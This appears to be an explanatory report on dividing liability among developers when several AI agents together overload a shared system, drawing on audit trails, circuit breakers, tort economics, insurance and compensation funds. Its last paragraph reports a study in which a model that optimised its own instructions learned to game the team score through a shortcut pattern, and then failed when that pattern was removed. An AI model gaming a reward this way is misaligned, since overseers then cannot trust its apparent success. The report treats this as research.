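The SEC approved further cost cuts in March 2026. XBRL's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the SEC expects the cuts to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, partly by requiring less data retention.

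Privacy has been another problem, because the original plan was to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC gradually dropped these requirements, and since January 2026 the trail has not had to include customer details. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trading across several brokers, and ask a broker for the name if they need it. This would be a good model for AI agents, since an investigator could see that the same deployer was behind several overloads before learning who it was.

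People also disagree about who should run the audit trail. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, blames the cost overruns on flaws in the trail's funding and governance in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible, with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

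### Circuit breakers and price bands

The audit trail can't stop a crash, because firms have until the next morning to report. Circuit breakers are meant to do that, using only public prices. Under rules that US exchanges adopted in 2013, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

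An earlier version of the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger during the Flash Crash because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell by only about 9%, while some share prices fell almost to zero. A system-wide measure can therefore miss a severe local problem. Regulators responded by adding price bands for individual shares. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A share that fell steadily by 1% every five minutes would never reach the edge of the band, though it would lose about 11% in an hour.

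The evidence on how well these measures work is mixed. The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but nobody can know what would have happened without them. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some of these pauses probably made matters worse, because traders struggled to value a fund while shares it held were not trading.

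China had a much worse experience with the breaker it introduced in January 2016, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt prevents them from selling. The thresholds were also so close that a small further fall after the pause could end the day's trading. AI agents might likewise rush to send their work if they expected a shared system to close at 60 units, so a queue would be safer than a complete stop.

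### Applying these ideas to AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* adapts several of these measures to markets where AI agents trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the whole market for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. The response would begin with higher charges or slower access for the agents involved and could end with a pause of all non-essential activity. The market would resume full operation once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

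Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents for the harm they do to others. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes it slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay more to add a document that is 95% redundant than to add a new one. Every transaction would go into a tamper-resistant record. They acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet fully developed in practice. A wrong estimate of the harm could deter agents from adding useful documents, since duplicates sometimes serve as backups.

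In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated similar measures. Their circuit breaker temporarily freezes an agent if the average estimated probability that its interactions are harmful passes a threshold. The table shows the results for different thresholds.

| Threshold | Average probability of harm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
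| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest threshold had the worst result on both measures, so a stricter breaker is not necessarily safer. This breaker checks each agent separately, so it would not have tripped for A, B or C if each agent's own record looked acceptable. We can also learn little from it about the market-wide pause that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

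Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules reduced welfare by 40% without making interactions safer. That comparison is weak because the simulation with strict rules also had different payoffs and a different mix of agents, including an adversarial one. Their results for individual measures are more informative. Raising a tax on transactions from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while the probability of harm rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. Most agents followed fixed scripts, so they could not respond to the tax by behaving better. In a separate simulation, charges for harm combined with an adaptive rule for accepting interactions reduced measured harm by 34%.

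## What does each way of assigning responsibility encourage developers to do?

Rules that divide a harm into shares usually encourage developers to do too little to prevent it, because holding back reduces what a developer pays by less than the harm it prevents. A rule that charges only developers who exceed a well-chosen limit can give every developer enough reason to hold back, but somebody has to know where to set the limits. Economists have developed a lot of theory about this, but there is very little evidence about AI developers.

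In the calculations below, each agent's developer also deploys it, and each unserved unit costs the victims a dollar.

### What a developer saves by sending less

In the shared-capacity example, the harm falls by $1 if any agent sends one unit less. A developer has enough reason to hold back that unit if its own bill also falls by $1. The table shows how much the bill falls under four rules.

| Rule | A saves | B saves | C saves | Total charged |
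|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its but-for effect | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $90 |
| Split in proportion to load | $0.70 | $0.58 | $0.52 | $40 |
| Shapley shares | $0.67 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $40 |
| Equal split | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 | $40 |

If A sends 49 units instead of 50, the total harm falls by $1, but A's Shapley share falls by only about 67 cents, from $18.33 to $17.67. B's and C's shares fall by about 17 cents each, although neither changed its behaviour. Suppose that delaying one unit until the evening costs A's developer 80 cents. The delay would be worthwhile overall, but the developer would lose 13 cents under the Shapley split and 47 cents under an equal split.

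Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, model the same problem with two firms that dump waste at one landfill. Each extra load does more damage than the one before, and each firm pays in proportion to what it dumped. When one firm dumps more, the other pays part of the added damage, so both dump too much. The shared system is an extreme case, since the first 60 units do no harm and every later unit does $1 of harm. If every unit did the same harm from the start, a split by load would remove this problem.

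*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that Shapley shares work well when victims are fully compensated. Here the victims receive the whole $40, but A's developer still saves only 67 cents, so full compensation is not enough to make the shares work well.

The but-for charge is the only one of the four that gives developers the full saving. Kornhauser and Revesz report that Miceli and Segerson (1991) proposed a similar rule, under which each party pays for the extra damage it causes, and found that it leads parties to take the right amount of care and make the right decisions about whether to take part. But the but-for charge collects $90 for a $40 harm. If the victims received all $90, they would profit from overloads, so the other $50 would have to go to someone else, such as the government. That makes the charge more like a fine or a tax than ordinary damages.

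### Holmström's theorem

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmstrom studied a similar problem in teams that share what they produce. According to Rasmusen's (1987) summary of Holmstrom's theorem, no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can get them to put in the efficient amount of effort.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if a court can measure the total harm but can't tell which agent sent what. Suppose the harm rises from $40 to $41. Any of the three agents could have sent the extra unit, so the court can deter all of them only by raising each bill by $1. The bills then rise by $3 in total while the harm rises by only $1, so they can't always add up to the harm. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* proves the theorem in much the same way, by imagining a small loss that any member could have caused and adding up the amounts needed to deter each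 of them.

Holmstrom's solution was to have an outsider run a scheme whose payments do not balance. In the shared-capacity example, the outsider could collect the $90 and pay the victims $40. It could also refund the other $50 equally to the three developers, which might seem fairer. Each would get back $16.67, leaving A paying $23.33, B $13.33 and C $3.33. The refunds would have to stay the same whatever the developers did, because otherwise they would weaken the incentive. If A then cut its load to 10 units, there would be no harm and no charges, but the outsider would still owe the developers $50.

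The theorem assumes that nobody can observe what each member did, but investigators with good logs can often see what each AI agent did. Shapley shares and a split by load use that information but still give part of each developer's saving to the others.

### Charging only those who exceed a limit

The logs are more useful under a fault rule. Suppose a regulator gives A, B and C limits of 30, 18 and 12, which add up to 60, and charges the developer of any agent that exceeds its limit for the resulting harm. If B and C comply and A sends 31 units, one unit goes unserved and A's developer pays $1. The developer would save the whole dollar by returning A to 30. If all three agents comply, there is no harm and no developer pays.

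The three developers might still be tempted to exceed their limits together and split the damages. Kornhauser and Revesz show that this can't last if the regulator has set the limits correctly, because the developers would together pay for all the extra harm, which would be more than they gained. At least one of them would therefore do better to comply. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, had already argued that a fault rule can be efficient even if courts divide damages among careless parties in different ways, because a party that expects the others to be careful also expects to pay all the damages if it is careless.

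This depends on making the careless party pay for all the extra harm. Suppose B sends 28 units while A and C comply, so the total is 70 and the harm is $10. Under joint and several liability, B pays $10. If B owes only in proportion to its load, it pays $4 and the victims bear the other $6, because A and C did nothing wrong.

To set the limits correctly, a regulator must know the system's capacity, which agents will be active, and how much each developer would lose by waiting. Suppose C sends urgent scans and A sends routine reports, and delaying a report until the evening costs A ten cents. The best limits would move 8 units from A to C so that C could send all 20. If the limits are 30, 18 and 12, C may send 20 units anyway and pay $8 for the harm. A could prevent that harm for 80 cents by delaying eight reports, but it has no reason to because it is within its limit.

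A fault rule also does little to limit the number of agents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses economist Steven Shavell's distinction between care, such as how cautiously someone drives, and activity, such as how many miles they drive. A careful driver pays nothing under a fault rule, however far they drive. Similarly, if a fourth developer joins with its own limit, all four can comply and still overload the system until the regulator lowers the limits.

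### Merging, splitting and withdrawing

Developers can also change their bills by splitting or merging agents, without preventing any harm. The table compares what happens if A's developer splits its work between two agents of 25 units each with what happens if B and C become one agent.

| Rule | A as one agent | A as two agents | B and C separately | B and C as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | $40.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $40.00 |
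| Shapley shares | $18.33 | $20.00 | $21.67 | $20.00 |
| Equal split | $13.33 | $20.00 | $26.67 | $20.00 |
| Split by load | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

The first three rules reward merging agents and penalise splitting them, while dividing responsibility by load does neither. A fault rule can reward splitting. If the regulator gives every agent its own limit of 30, A's developer can register a second agent and send 60 units without breaking a rule. Developers also benefit from splitting if the law excuses trivial contributors. A regulator can remove some of this incentive by counting companies instead of agents, although a developer could set up more companies.

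If one company owned all three agents, it would bear the whole $40 and save the full dollar for each unit it held back. Common ownership would work well for a shared server but badly for pricing agents, because customers benefit when those agents' owners compete.

Some rules also drive out developers whose work is worth more than the harm it adds. Suppose C sends only one unit, so the total is 81 and the harm is $21. C has added $1 of harm but owes $7 under an equal split, so its developer would withdraw even if running that unit was worth $5. Shapley shares have the opposite problem. With its original 20 units, C adds $20 of harm but owes only $8.33, so a developer that earned $10 from the work would carry on.

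### Poor records and one-sided contracts

Keeping poor records can be as profitable as being careful. In the earlier example of C's incomplete log, charging C its lowest plausible Shapley share cuts its bill by $5, as much as it would save by holding back ten units. If the investigator instead charged C its highest plausible share, $13.33, the incomplete log would add $5 to its bill.

A developer might also avoid controlling its agents, since it may be easier to deny responsibility for an agent that nobody supervised. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that some legal rules about human agents would create this perverse incentive if courts applied them to software. It recommends assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

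Contracts can move the cost of harm to another company, which is useful if that company can prevent the harm more cheaply, but not if it is just a weaker negotiator. In the flats case, company X might make Y and Z promise to cover any losses from plans made by X's orchestrator. X would then have less reason to check whether their jobs clashed, even though only X could see both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that contracts divide losses between providers and deployers but do nothing for the person harmed. It adds that a supervisor who approves an agent's last step can face liability while the designer of the component that caused the error does not.

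Contracts can also move risk towards large developers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed in its filing to go public that it had given uncapped indemnities. These are promises to cover another party's losses without a fixed maximum.

### Joint and several liability when someone can't pay

A developer with few assets has little reason to care about a large bill. If A's developer has only $10, it loses $10 whether its Shapley share is $18.33 or $12. It would have to hold back more than 13 units to save any money.

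Joint and several liability can make the other developers either more careful or less careful in this situation. Suppose A's developer has no money and sends 50 units regardless.

| | B owes | B saves by sending one unit less |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $13.33 | $0.50 |
| Joint and several liability, B can pay in full | $24.62 | $0.97 |
| Joint and several liability, B has only $20 | $24.62 | $0.00 |

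If B's developer can pay, joint and several liability gives it almost the full saving from holding back, because it also has to cover part of A's share. If it has only $20, it will lose everything anyway, so holding back the first four units saves it nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one party's insolvency leads another to act as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better at preventing harm.

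The usual objection to joint and several liability is that it is hard on small contributors. In an example adapted from others' work, a victim claims $100 from two defendants, one 25% at fault and the other 75%, and has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers $75 on average, compared with $50 under several liability. But the smaller contributor pays an average of $31.25 and the larger one $43.75, so the smaller contributor pays more than 70% as much as the larger one despite having only a third as much fault.

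Joint and several liability makes most sense when the parties can choose and supervise one another. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of surgery, where a patient may sue the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the hospital and the nurses. A hospital can refuse to work with a careless surgeon, but a developer whose agent shares a server with strangers' agents can't choose among those strangers unless the firm that runs the server lets it see who they are.

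### Making one company pay

A presumption that the orchestrator's developer is responsible makes one company pay for all the harm. In the flats case, X would save the full cost of every accident it prevented, and it couldn't assume that Y or Z would deal with the problem. The legal scholar J. Shahar Dillbary argues that making one person solely liable can be efficient even if the choice is arbitrary, such as the tallest bystander or the one with blue eyes, because everyone then knows who has to act.

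Dillbary's argument is strongest if one person can prevent the whole harm. In the flats, X could have done so by comparing the two jobs. But Y knew more about its sealant than X did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, applying Shavell's work, warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. A rebuttable presumption is a reasonable compromise because Y still faces some risk of liability.

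X might respond by letting its orchestrator use only agents that X had tested. That would probably prevent some accidents, but it would also make it harder for small suppliers to find work.

Nuclear power provides a precedent. In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant is the only company liable for an accident, even if a supplier's part caused it. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and the operator knows how much insurance to buy. It is hard to tell how much this rule has contributed to safety, because regulators also inspect nuclear plants closely.

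*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) suggests a narrower presumption. A developer would be presumed liable if a victim showed that the developer's agent caused the injury by departing from published reliability methods or good industry practice. This would give developers a reason to follow those methods. But the presumption would not help victims of A, B and C unless good practice included checking the total load.

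### Compulsory insurance

Insurance ensures there is money for victims, but it weakens the incentive to take care. If an insurer pays 80% of A's Shapley share, sending one unit less saves A's developer only about 13 cents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall if the insurer does enough to counteract moral hazard, for example by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover those that don't follow safety rules.

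Whether the agents have the same insurer matters a great deal for collective harms. An insurer that covered A, B and C would bear the whole $40, so it would gain the full dollar from each unit they held back. It could also require all three to use a queue. Three separate insurers would have much the same problem as the three developers.

Trout's proposal would require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. It would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they cover, because a company that uses one is really insuring itself. Trout expects a shared insurer to invest more in safety research, since it would benefit from improvements at every company it covered. However, a single insurer could overcharge its customers or make the same mistake about all of them.

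Insurers have a mixed record on safety in other industries. Trout cites some that enforced private safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information. The proposal also suits Trout's employer, which insures AI but did not fund the research.

Insurers' capacity is also limited. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and concludes from mid-2025 figures that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay that much themselves, while several AI startups probably could not. Those startups' finances have changed greatly since then. Even so, Sellers reports that Anthropic warned in its 2026 filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

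### Compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays victims without anyone first having to decide who was responsible, which is a big advantage when no one can identify the agents. A victim has to show only that the harm happened and that the fund covers that kind of harm. Haykel points to the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion in industry money since the 1980s.

Whether a fund encourages care depends on how it raises its money. A's developer saves nothing by holding back a unit if every developer pays the same annual fee, but saves 40 cents if the fund raises $40 through a charge on all 100 units. Haykel warns that nobody has enough data to set the right charges for AI agents, whose failures vary far more than oil spills or vaccine injuries do. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others.

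The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that party, which avoids some of the moral hazard. A similar fund could pay the victims of an AI accident while investigators were still working out each developer's share of the responsibility. If no developer was liable, the fund would bear the cost. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow trial, such as unauthorised payments by AI financial agents.

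### Immunity in return for audits

Two American bills introduced in 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accepted other forms of scrutiny. Under California's SB 813, private organisations chartered by the state's attorney general would audit and certify developers. Certified developers would have a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would give developers immunity for errors their AI systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use them. Developers would have to publish details of each system's training data, limits and known failures, and the professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

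Supporters of such bills argue that developers will reveal more about their safety practices if they don't fear that victims will use the information in court. Haykel raises several objections. The auditors would compete for developers' business and might do so by being lenient. An audit could be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. Developers with the most dangerous products could decide not to take part.

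Separate audits can also miss collective harms. Audits of A, B and C would have found that each agent kept to its limits. Full immunity would then remove the developers' remaining reason to hold back, even though nobody had checked the agents' combined effect. An audit would have to test the agents together, or at least examine what happens when they share a busy system.

Haykel also considers weaker protection for developers. A cap on damages would leave them some reason to be careful, but they would save nothing by reducing harm beyond the cap. Immunity that covers only customers' claims seems better suited to collective harms, because strangers who never agreed to the risk could still sue.

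### How have developers and insurers responded?

Insurers have responded more visibly than developers, mostly by trying to avoid the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

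Some insurers see a business opportunity in AI liability. In November, Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported a new policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. A buyer would need to check whether such a policy covers harm that occurs when its agent works exactly as intended.

In theory, AI exclusions in insurance policies should make companies more careful, because they bear more of their own losses. But this works only if they know about the exclusions. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost their existing AI cover without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Other companies may use less AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from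 AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries about this and calls for government action to build an AI insurance market.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the threat of liability has changed how developers test or design AI agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over harms allegedly linked to ChatGPT. In it, the law professor Ryan Calo says that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. His prediction is sensible, but the lawsuits don't yet show that it is right.

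Developers respond to bad publicity. When an Amazon Alexa device suggested that a child touch a coin to an exposed plug, Amazon quickly released an update. When a support chatbot at the coding company Cursor invented a policy and customers cancelled their subscriptions, the company apologised, gave refunds and promised to label its AI replies. Trout argues that such market pressure works reasonably well when products harm their own customers, but much less well when they harm strangers. Collective harms are likely to be among the hardest for markets to discourage, because customers may never learn whose agents were involved.

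Trout also doubts that money is the main consideration for leading AI companies. He suggests that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share has more influence on how much these companies spend on preventing catastrophes. If so, better rules for dividing liability may achieve less than the calculations imply.

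### Do AI agents respond to their share?

The evidence about the agents themselves is better. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether language models behave as Holmstrom's theory predicts. An agent could earn 0.35 points by answering an easy question, or spend points to look up a hidden danger to another agent's task. If it looked up the danger, the team earned 1 more point, and the agent kept a share of it. If the lookup took 0.10 points, the agent gave up 0.45 points in total, so it gained only if its share was more than 45%.

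Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model, while the other agent followed a script. The table shows how often three models looked up the danger when this would leave them slightly worse or slightly better off.

| Model | Slightly worse off | Slightly better off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% |

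Claude Fable 5 helped far more often. It looked up the danger in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs perfectly. But it helped much less in a fuller version of the game, where the other agent also made its own choices. It then looked up the danger in 56% of cases when this was free and in 6% when it took 0.15 off its payoff. A developer therefore can't safely assume that an agent will help others at a loss to itself just because it did so in one test.

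Rewarding the whole team for its results can also teach agents a shortcut. Malenfant had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 improve its own instructions to raise the score. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped looking up which option was dangerous, because they had learned that it was always the most attractive one. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when the least attractive option was the dangerous one.
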